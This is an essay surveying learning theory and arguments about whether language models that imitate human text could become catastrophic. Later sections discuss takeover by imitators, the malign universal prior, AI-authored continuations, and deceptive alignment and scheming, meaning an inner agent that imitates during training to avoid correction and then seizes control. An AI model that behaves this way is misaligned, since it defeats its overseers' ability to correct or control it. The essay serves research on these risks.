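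These theorems concern which strings are valid, not which are harmful. Instructions for making a poison can be valid English, and an ungrammatical sentence is usually harmless. A generator could meet the requirement in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem by producing only harmful strings, as long as they were all new and valid.

### Random draws

Gold's adversary can delay a decisive example for any length of time, but when strings are drawn at random with known probabilities, a string's absence is evidence about the source. For example, if the language of all integers is known to produce −1 in one draw out of ten, the chance that it produces no −1 in a hundred draws is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives a similar proof that a learner eventually identifies the language with probability one. The learner waits until the first n strings of each of the first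 n languages would almost certainly have appeared. The estimate of 3 × 10¹² clean samples for excluding Q uses the same reasoning.

In 1988 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify the source distribution from random draws if that distribution is on a list of distributions whose probabilities a single algorithm can approximate. Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, extended this to a wider class of lists. Their learner compares the frequencies in the data with the probabilities in each candidate distribution and chooses the best match. The frequencies converge on the true probabilities by the law of large numbers, so the learner eventually settles on the right distribution.

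A learner that settles on the right distribution never finds out that it has done so. Vitányi and Chater compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which intersection is the last. No program can list all computable distributions, so the learner has to assume something about the source in advance. The definition in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) is more demanding, because it requires success for every distribution on every candidate language. A learner that knows nothing about the probabilities cannot decide how long to wait for −1, since for any wait, some distribution makes −1 too rare to be expected in that time.

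The draws also have to be independent. Vitányi and Chater give an example in which the data are a long run of a's. One hypothesis is that every symbol is an a. The other is that the first n symbols are a's, and then a single coin flip determines whether the rest are all a's or all b's. The two hypotheses make identical predictions for the first n symbols, so a training set of n or fewer symbols cannot distinguish them. Even if the a's continue forever, both remain acceptable explanations, because the second assigns that outcome a probability of one half.

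Developers can shuffle the documents in a training set to make them look more like independent draws. But people use a model after its training data end, and shuffling old documents provides no information about what changes later.

### Facts that appear only once

Even an ideal learner makes errors when it has too little data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) calculated a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

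In their model, a world is first drawn at random. It determines which facts are true and how often people write about each of them, which gives a language distribution. The training documents are then drawn at random from this distribution. The learner therefore faces a distribution over language distributions. Even after training, many possible worlds fit all the training documents but differ in facts that none of them mention, such as what someone ate for lunch.

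Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate, a method from 1953, to estimate how much the learner has missed. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of documents. If a document's fact appears nowhere else, that fact would have been new to a learner trained on all the other documents. The share of such documents is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a new fact.

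Suppose that share is 20%. A calibrated model, in their sense, produces statements about as often as people do: those it generates with probability z also make up, on average, a share z of human writing. Such a model has to devote about 20% of its output to statements that were not in its training data. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and there are far more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all of the 20% will be false. The simplest version of their bound is:

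hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents in which 200,000 facts appear once, and there are a million false statements for every true one. The minimum is then 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

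The researchers assume that every document is true, so the source produces no errors, and neither would a language model that had learned it exactly. The errors arise because the data don't determine which set of facts is true, and a model must spread its probability across the possibilities to predict well.

The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums. It also applies only to calibrated models, so developers can avoid it by giving up calibration. Post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less likely to assert things it hasn't learned, and GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after post-training. The exam measured calibration differently from the theorem, but the change is in the direction Kalai and Vempala would expect.

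### Artificial languages with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers who want to measure a model's errors directly have to construct a language. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and then used it as the source, so that they could compute the exact probability of any sentence it produced. They trained new networks on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

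The new networks underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the KL divergence cannot be negative. The more informative result is that the missing probability went to damaged sentences. When the researchers randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and substituted tokens, the network gave the resulting sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million fresh sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared. LeBrun and colleagues caution that real language probably has more structure than their artificial one.

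Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, found a similar leak, in which their network consistently gave some probability to words that could never come next. They trained it on an artificial language where each word depends only on the previous two, with probabilities taken from a collection of children's stories. They measured the ambiguity of a context by the exponential of its entropy, which is 2 when the next word is either "tea" or "coffee" with equal probability. Among contexts that appeared equally often in training, the network was less accurate on the more ambiguous ones. More parameters and longer training helped at every level of ambiguity, while larger embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a context inside the network, helped mainly with ambiguous contexts.

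Zucchet and colleagues then tested a real language model with one billion parameters. The true probabilities are unknown for real text, so they compared its predictions with those of a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two models again differed more in ambiguous contexts. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case because the large model also makes errors. The researchers expect greater scale to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

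In these two studies, the learned distribution puts too little probability on rare valid text and too much on text that the source would seldom or never produce. A third study, *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* by Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, shows a clearer failure. They used a language consisting of the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. They assigned probabilities to the numbers in several ways and, for each one, trained a small network on a sample of about 200,000 numbers. The table gives the estimated KL divergence from the true distribution at the start and end of training.

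| How probability depends on the number | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every number | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Rises steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Bell-shaped, concentrated near one million | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The last row looks worse than it is because Ranga and colleagues estimate the divergence from squared differences in log probability, which is accurate only when the distributions are already close. Their plots show a good fit near the peak. They also found that the network gave too much probability to short numbers that often occur inside longer ones, especially "one", presumably because it also appears in numbers such as "one hundred and nine".

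The network learned the pattern that repeats every ten numbers because a number's last word usually reveals its place in the cycle. For example, thirty-two and seventy-two both end in "two". No single word reveals the remainder after division by three, and the network ended up with a nearly uniform distribution on that pattern.

Under the researchers' formula, about 62% of the training numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, and only about 4% leave a remainder of 2. Sorting the 200,000 examples by remainder would make this difference obvious, but the network gave all three groups roughly the same probability.

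## How could a distribution that fits human text lead to catastrophe?

Most differences between a learned distribution and human writing are harmless, such as wrong probabilities for number words. Text about a disaster is usually harmless too. Novelists have often described the end of the world, and a model that matched human writing perfectly would also describe it if given the opening of such a novel.

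An alternative distribution must meet three conditions to lead to catastrophe. It must fit the training text about as well as the intended distribution, because training would otherwise push the model away from it. It must differ from the intended distribution on some later input. Its output on that input must also cause harm rather than only describe it, for example because a person follows the advice, a program runs the code, or the developers have given the model access to an email account. The distribution Q, which differs from human writing in about one document in a trillion, meets the first two conditions. Whether Q is catastrophic depends on what it produces in those rare contexts and on who or what acts on it.

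### From a plan to its effects

Several researchers have argued that a model trained to imitate people could still wipe them out. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six such arguments in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. One comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions lead to a goal) must have that ability somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the part of the system that does this reasoning then discovers that controlling people is the best way to reach its goals, and takes control of them.

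Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan does not carry it out. A reasoning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what the actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes, the routine returns a list of keystrokes, and no factory receives an order until something types them. An imitator runs the routine as an intermediate step in predicting what a person would type. The plan would take effect by itself only if the available actions were changes to the memory of the computer running the model, and predicting human reasoning doesn't involve planning such changes.

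Developers who let a model send emails or run commands turn only its final output into actions. If the model imitates people, that output is a prediction of what a person would do, so the danger depends on whether the prediction is wrong in a harmful way.

### Would an imitator take control?

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and Cohen and Hutter argue that anyone who did would be very unlikely to accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they argue, it will probably not do this. They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise must justify every step carefully.

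How much this proves depends on what "imitate well" means. Q imitates people almost perfectly by any average measure, yet it could behave unlike any human in its rare contexts. The argument shows that training never rewards a takeover, but not that training would remove a tendency towards one that appears only in contexts outside the training set. A learner would also need some reason to acquire such a tendency, and most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are attempts to give one.

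A critic who accepted the paper's conclusion disputed its first premise. The critic argued that nobody has ever taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the lack of examples is not evidence of what people would do if they could. The critic thought that many people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could get away with it, and would be surprised if fewer than one in ten would. A defender of the paper replied that people gain power gradually and lose interest in gaining more, so someone who receives ten million dollars will usually invest it safely instead of gambling it for ten trillion. The defender added that there would be many imitators of humans, and none would become all-powerful overnight.

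The critic agreed imitators would probably share human caution about large risks, but thought they would be safe mainly because they would be weak. That safety disappears as models become more capable. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that good imitations of them would not be either.

This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Extinction would kill the ruler's own family and friends, so few people would probably choose it, although this too is a guess about a situation no one has been in. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not rule out permanent tyranny, which could also count as a catastrophe. Their conclusion also covers only imitation learners. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods pose a serious risk of extinction,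 because training rewards these agents for competence instead of likeness to humans. A chatbot that has been through reinforcement learning is somewhere between these two kinds of system.

### The universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a way for a predictor to acquire a disastrous exception just by preferring simple explanations. His predictor is an idealised one due to Ray Solomonoff. It considers every possible program that could have produced its data and gives each a starting weight that halves with every additional bit of length:

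prior weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

The resulting distribution over data is the universal prior. The predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), when a program without any randomness computes a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur or how serious they are.

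Christiano imagined that people use this predictor on data from a camera and base important decisions on the results. The honest explanation of the data is a program that computes our universe and reads off what the camera records. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program also has to specify one particular camera on one particular planet, which takes many more. That leaves room for a rival, which works as follows:

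1. A very short program computes a different universe with simple laws. Christiano thought that Turing machines (simple mathematical models of computers) with only two to four internal states could probably do this.
2. Intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
3. Its scientists find that their physics is simple, so programs containing them have a noticeable weight in the universal prior. Anyone who relies on that prior is open to their influence.
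4. They work out which data such people would feed to a predictor, and they reproduce those data in a part of their universe that a short program could read.
5. The predictor gives their program more weight with each correct prediction. When a decision matters enough, they send a false one that serves their own ends.

If a text corpus takes the place of the camera, the rival matches human writing until a wrong continuation would be useful to its authors. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will want to influence the prior and be able to do so.

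Christiano thought that programs of this kind could plausibly make up more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight. A billionth corresponds to only about 30 bits. Even if a civilisation had just a one in a thousand chance of attempting the project, the explanation would be only about ten bits longer.

Cohen and Hutter object that this account leaves out most of the complexity of the explanation involving the beings. The beings don't know which world they are dealing with, so they have to pick one at random from all the worlds where a false prediction would benefit them. The predictor then has a simpler explanation, in which the data come directly from a randomly chosen world of that kind and no beings are involved. Both explanations have to specify the camera's location, so that gives the one with the beings no advantage. And if the explanation with the beings were simpler,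 we should also conclude that a distant intelligence has been feeding us everything we have ever seen.

Below his 2021 forum post *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Cohen had already tried to quantify the disagreement in an exchange with Christiano. The table gives his estimates. He thought each range had about a 50% chance of still containing his estimate after more thought.

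| What the explanation has to specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Their program has not yet produced any output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to reproduce data from important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to send a false prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
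| **Total with the beings** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct sampling of important data, without the beings** | **30** | 18–100 |

With the later figure, the explanation without the beings is 51 bits shorter, so its prior weight is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as large. But if every step with the beings took the fewest bits in its range and direct sampling took the most, the explanation with the beings would be 56 bits shorter. Cohen noted that the ranges are correlated, which makes this combination unlikely.

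Christiano replied that the first three rows should be a single item. A program could search many possible worlds for whatever signal a civilisation would build to attract the program's attention, and he expected this to be simpler than a search for important predictors. Cohen tentatively put the difference between the two searches at only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that 20 bits for the two decisions would mean only about one civilisation in a million tries, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

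Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the beings could control the output. Nothing inside a program's universe shows which parts of it the program prints. Cohen's example is a machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes of zeros and ones. It can be in 10 × 2³ = 80 situations, and in each it can print 0, print 1 or print nothing. The beings would face 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible output rules with no evidence to choose between them. Christiano answered that the beings don't have to find the right rule. They can build signals in many places at once, and the signals need only be easier to read than an ordinary camera, whose makers did not design it with the output rule in mind. He acknowledged that the camera has some advantage because it exists earlier in history, when there is less else in the universe to read.

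Another objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings live inside programs, so strictly speaking they can neither use the prior nor simulate anyone who does. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said he had in mind systems that reason about the prior without running all its programs. The beings then have a motive only if their choices affect what such a system concludes about them, and he expected many people to disagree with him mainly on that point. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* moves towards his view, though with many reservations. Its author thinks the argument gains some credibility because the universal prior ignores the fact that a predictor in our universe must run on something in our universe.

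The argument depends mostly on which of two programs is shorter. No experiment can measure that directly, because even if someone wrote both programs in a particular language, shorter versions might exist. Christiano's set-up explicitly ignores running time, so for language models a more useful question is whether training favours short programs regardless of how long they take to run. A network does far too little computation per token to simulate a universe, so it could at most reason about such beings in the abstract. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano regards the argument as possibly rather than probably correct for the advanced systems that people will build.

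### Planning without human limits

A harmful exception could arise in a more ordinary way if the model learned how people plan but got one detail wrong. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity will imitate human decisions by learning something close to the process behind them, which includes planning. The model probably won't learn that process exactly, and a slightly different planner could have dangerous aims. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model plans the same way without that limit. The model would then have reason to acquire money and power that a person would not bother with.

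Cohen and Hutter restate this more strongly, saying that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and that the optimal way to achieve most things involves taking control of the world first. They reply that nobody has ever acted optimally in that sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying very hard, but is easy to tell from someone who seizes the world's resources to make the paper perfect. In a few contexts, people might happen to act optimally by a more ordinary standard. To conclude that people are optimal only in those contexts, a learner would need a cumbersome model with one rule for most of the data and special rules for the rest. A dataset of only optimal actions would remove the need for special rules, but nobody could compile one because people can't reliably recognise optimal actions.

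Data can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose that a planner with no time limit is ten bits simpler than a human-like one, so a Bayesian learner starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the unlimited planner. The learner then reads that someone spent her savings on a holiday. The human-like planner would do this with probability 0.9, and the unlimited planner with probability 0.001, because the money would have been worth more later. The odds fall to 1.1 to 1. After a second independent example, they are about 800 to 1 in favour of the human-like planner. Human writing contains a great many such choices.

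Cohen and Hutter's reply works because the two planners disagree about holidays. It would work less well against a planner that wants power but expects any attempt to seize it to fail, since that planner would also make no attempt. The planner's other habits, including rest, generosity and carelessness, would still have to match human ones closely, and each of these makes it more complicated. Krueger's weaker claim, that the model gets some limit slightly wrong, holds up better against the reply than the claim about optimal action. But the smaller the mistake, the less reason there is to expect it to cause a catastrophe.

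Krueger thought the Bayesian objection was very good, but he had in mind a neural network that learns partly through sudden general insights, which it later refines. It might first discover planning and only afterwards learn that people plan over short periods, use rules of thumb and observe various limits. The model could be dangerous in between, which would matter if it could affect the world during training or if training stopped too early. Researchers could look for this interval by saving copies of a model throughout training and testing how far ahead each one plans and whether it ignores limits that people observe.

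The post qualifies its conclusion by noting that small errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that cannot represent this kind of planning. It adds that imitation is difficult because the person may have information about the situation that the model lacks, and without it the best-fitting explanation of the person's choices may look very different.

### Text by an AI author

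All of the replies so far assume that the model is imitating a human. In the 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern Branwen considered a model that imitates something else. As Cohen and Hutter restate the idea, an imitator comes to treat its own recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as expected, with the AI taking over and humanity dying. Branwen presented this as plausible enough to discuss, but not as likely.

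Cohen and Hutter see no reason for the model to make this mistake on its own, because humans wrote its training data and "a human wrote this" is the better explanation. Someone could cause it deliberately by prompting the model with the opening of such a story. Even then, the model would be predicting a human author of fiction, who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author would describe the plan in enough detail for a novel but not enough for it to work in reality, even if the text went straight to a computer terminal.

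That is a good answer to the story about fiction. It is weaker if the training text includes writing by real AI systems, as web text now does, because "an AI wrote this" is then the better explanation for some documents.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this danger in detail. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera would show, where the camera stands for the whole process by which developers collect text from the world. A prompt is evidence that certain text has appeared in front of the camera. The model infers what state of the world would best explain that text and predicts what else the camera would record. If the prompt reports that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model should infer that the treasure is already there.

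The same inference can lead to an AI author when a prompt asks for something that people are unlikely to have written. Suppose the prompt is the start of a correct and complete solution to a famous research problem. Suppose also that the model gives a superhuman AI author a prior probability of 0.001, and that such an author would produce this text with probability 10⁻² while a human would do so with probability 10⁻⁶. The odds for the AI author are then

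(0.001 × 10⁻²) ÷ (0.999 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10 to 1

or a probability of 91%. The model has made no mistake. It would continue as it expects that AI to continue, and the AI might be one that wants to mislead its readers. Asking the model to write the next line of a conversation labelled "AI" invites the same problem more directly.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose using models only to predict humans, preferably humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. One technique is to insert each training document's real date and web address at random points in its text. A user can then prompt the model with the date and address of a trustworthy source. If a particular mark appears on human documents a thousand times as often as on AI ones, the odds in the example that an AI wrote the document fall from 10:1 to about 1:100. This works only if the model has learned that the marks are reliable,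 so the researchers recommend that developers never mislabel a training document. Users can also supply other evidence, such as several independent reviews of the work or signed statements from experts.

None of this lets a user specify facts about the world. A user can specify in a prompt that the camera recorded a signature, but not that the person who signed was honest. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second prompt produced only a claim to have solved the problem, which is much easier to write than a solution.

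Setting a prompt in the future makes advanced research more plausible, but the future may contain many powerful AI systems whose output nobody should trust. Setting it in the present makes such research so improbable that the model may infer a strange explanation, such as a malign AI. Models may also misinterpret the dates. In an informal test, an earlier OpenAI model from the same family classified one newspaper article as inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic when dated 2100.

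To cause a catastrophe, the model would also need to be able to work out what a superhuman AI would write. A weak model would imitate one poorly, much as Cohen and Hutter's novelist would. But Yudkowsky's example of the prime factors showed that the best predictor of a text can be more capable than any human, so models may not stay that weak. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a model of human ability would be untrustworthy while it tried to imitate a malign AI. Researchers can test the inference on current models by varying the evidence of AI authorship in a prompt, holding the task fixed, and checking whether the model's answers become less honest or its code less secure.

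### Deceptive alignment

The last of these stories is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a trained system pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the idea in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with examples that involve reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator, where training could produce a network with an agent inside it. The agent would understand that it runs on a computer on Earth, and that gradient descent will change its parameters if it predicts wrongly during training. It would therefore make the network imitate people until training ends, then use the outputs to take control.

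This network can have exactly the same loss on the training set as one that simply imitates. It is the clearest example of a network that fits the training text but has a reason to stop imitating later. The 2019 paper claimed only that gradient descent might find such a network, not that it was more likely to find one than an honest imitator.

Cohen and Hutter first question whether an inner agent would believe that its choices affect a lasting outside world. The agent would exist only because it helps the network predict, and to do that it needs to understand only how its choices affect the network's computation. Its model of the world can stop at the network's prediction. Believing that its choices also affect the outside world would add complexity without improving any prediction, since none of its choices has ever had a visible effect there.

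Cohen and Hutter developed this point in reply to a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky, in which a part of the predictor that directs its attention decides to take over the world to make its predictions more accurate. They argue that a model of Earth describes only what the agent actually does. To choose between actions, the agent also has to know what would happen if it acted differently, which requires an additional rule for which part of which computer to change in the model for each possible action. This is their answer to the possible objection that a good predictor of people already has a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on, and so needs nothing more to hold the extra belief.

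This makes the extra belief less natural, but perhaps not by much. The training text includes many explanations of how developers train and use language models, so the network will probably represent these facts anyway. It is still unclear whether anything inside the network would use them to choose its outputs. Researchers could test this by telling a model truthfully whether it is in training and checking whether its behaviour changes.

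Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that training would gradually remove the agent even if it appeared. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time. A fixed "yes" would do the same job, so a preference for simple solutions would replace the agent with that. The agent also can't protect its parameters through its choice of outputs. Approval is the only choice that avoids correction, and even then the update to its parameters is very unlikely to be zero.

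How fast the erosion would be is less clear. Suppose the agent computes a number s and approves the imitation with weight g = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With the remaining weight, it substitutes an answer that gives the human's next token no probability. If the imitating part gives that token a probability p, then

loss = −ln(g × p), and the slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − g)

At s = 0 the slope is −0.5, so training strongly pushes the agent towards approval. At s = 15 the slope is about −0.0000003, and it multiplies the gradient of every parameter that affects the output only through s. Training would therefore hardly change an agent that approves firmly in every training context, even though the agent had done nothing clever to protect itself.

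The calculation leaves out several things that would strengthen Cohen and Hutter's argument. Many training methods rescale small gradients or shrink parameters that don't help reduce the loss. The agent's parameters may also affect the output in other ways, so training could put them to better use. Cohen and Hutter suggest that they could help the network recognise exceptions. The argument is more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters, but Cohen and Hutter expect a similar result. They compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of a recording, then trains only on images and gradually loses its ability to recognise artists. They don't present any of this as conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and nobody knows what future designs will be.

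Hubinger and his 2023 co-authors also think that pretraining on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. They think prediction is the easiest goal to instil because it is so simple, and they hope that tools for inspecting a network's internals can deal with the remaining risk. The two sides therefore disagree less about base models than their arguments suggest.

An experiment could test the erosion argument by training a network to behave differently after some signal, then training it further on ordinary text that never contains the signal. If the hidden behaviour faded quickly, that would support Cohen and Hutter. If it persisted, their second reply would be much weaker, but the result would not count against their first, because the experimenters would have put the behaviour there themselves.

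## What decides which of the fitting distributions a network learns?

When several distributions fit the training text equally well, which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method more likely to reach some solutions than others. This bias therefore affects whether a model keeps writing as people do in contexts that its training text doesn't cover. Researchers have tried to predict which solution a network will learn by counting the solutions that fit and by asking which is simplest.

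### Counting functions

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out a counting argument in a report on deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants later gives it a reason to behave well now. More schemers than honest models therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument also applies to distributions like Q, which departs from human writing only in rare contexts, because only one distribution matches human writing everywhere, while a vast number match it only on the training text.

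Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In their example, researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 pairs of numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 pairs right. Nearly all of these functions are wrong about almost every other pair. If training picked evenly among them, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of adding each new pair correctly. However, the network generalised to new pairs. Wider networks can represent more functions, so by the same reasoning they should do worse on new data, but they usually do better.

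Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to classify their training examples correctly and a separate set of examples badly. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a solution that scored 98.5% on the same test, even though some of the bad solutions were close to it.

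Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. That probability is undefined until someone specifies how to choose the chord. It is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it passes through a random point along a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

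A commenter objected that almost any way of choosing an AI's goals would make friendly ones rare, unless it contained a lot of specific information about friendliness. The reply was that most DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Training is also a selection process, and the training text gives it a lot of specific information about people. This doesn't establish that training selects for safety, but it does mean we learn little by counting possible goals before considering the training text.

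### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger and others replied in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay that a counting argument should count programs or settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Many more programs compute a simple function than a complex one, because a short program leaves more bits free to take any value.

In the addition example, suppose that each program is 20,000 bits long and a rule for addition takes 500 bits. The other 19,500 bits can be anything, so 2^19,500 programs add correctly. Storing the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, since each sum takes log₂ 19,999 ≈ 14.3 bits. That leaves 5,800 bits, so at most about 2^5,800 programs memorise the answers, including every way of using the spare bits to answer other questions. The programs that add outnumber the ones that memorise by about 2^13,700 to 1.

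This count gives each behaviour a weight that halves with every additional bit it requires, as the universal prior does. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes therefore described the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two ways of making the same point. His version of the counting argument no longer implies that networks will fail to generalise, so Belrose and Pope's addition example doesn't refute it.

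It also makes the disagreement about schemers more precise. Let h be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and let m be the extra bits a schemer needs in order to plan around its training. A schemer with one particular goal of g bits has a weight of 2^−(m+g). There are about 2^g goals of that length, so together they have a weight of about 2^−m. Comparing this group with the honest model gives

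weight of honest model ÷ weight of schemers ≈ 2^(m − h)

The number of goals cancels out. The schemers have about a million times as much weight as the honest model if the planning takes 20 fewer bits to specify than the intended goal, and about a millionth as much if it takes 20 more.

Byrnes argued that m matters little for a very capable system, because anyone asking about such a system already assumes that it can plan and deceive. But a model can have an ability without using it to choose every output, and connecting the ability to those choices may take additional bits. Byrnes's reasoning also reduces h, because a capable model will already represent what people want from it.

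Zack Davis, another participant, agreed with Belrose and Pope that an argument that counts possible goals but ignores simplicity would also support false conclusions. But he argued in 2025 that a bias towards simple solutions doesn't settle the question either, because the simplest solution might not be the one designers want. People who expect misalignment have to explain why the simplest solution that fits the data would be misaligned.

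Davis's example was a network trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the network learned to go to the coin. A vast number of stranger rules also fit those episodes, but they are more complicated. The first result was a failure, but a person who looked at the training levels could have predicted it.

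Another commenter replied that even after weighting by simplicity, the unwanted solutions far outweigh the wanted ones. Davis answered that the same claim would seem to rule out image classifiers and chatbots, which work only because networks often generalise as their designers hope. For instance, assistants tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. His answer is convincing about ordinary tasks but weaker about schemers, because a schemer would also do well on those tasks, so good performance doesn't distinguish it from an honest model.

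Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate component that can hold any content. They think a network learns habits suited to different contexts, and a "goal" is how people describe the resulting behaviour. On that view, there is no list of goals to count. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a bad argument for scheming can't justify such a low estimate by itself, so the estimate depends on what biases real networks have.

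### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs some bias. If all possible problems are equally likely, no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. In the addition example, the functions that fit the 992 answers divide evenly among the 19,999 possible answers to any new sum, so any prediction would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right.

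Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the theorem may not limit machine learning in practice, because real problems share structure that matches the biases of neural networks. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a million bit strings can be output by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, but real data usually compress well. In their experiments, even language models with random weights were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences, so some of the bias is present before training.

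A single artificial neuron shows where such a bias can come from. Suppose it has seven inputs, each on or off. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions that assign 0 or 1 to each combination. If all these functions were equally likely, the chance of getting "always 0" would be about one in 3 × 10³⁸. But the neuron computes "always 0" whenever all seven weights are negative. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of that is one in 128.

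In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues tested whether a bias towards simple functions explains what larger networks learn. They trained networks to classify strings of zeros and ones. They changed how the starting weights were drawn to move networks between an ordered regime, where the bias is strong, and a chaotic one, where it is weaker. They used Bayes' rule to combine each network's initial bias with how well different functions fitted the data, and this accurately predicted which functions gradient descent found. They concluded that the bias is strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

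This is good evidence against the idea that training picks evenly among the functions that fit. It is much weaker evidence about language models and rare exceptions. "Simple" in these experiments refers to patterns in short strings of bits, and there is no agreed way to measure whether "write as a person would" is simpler than "write as a person would until the year 2031".

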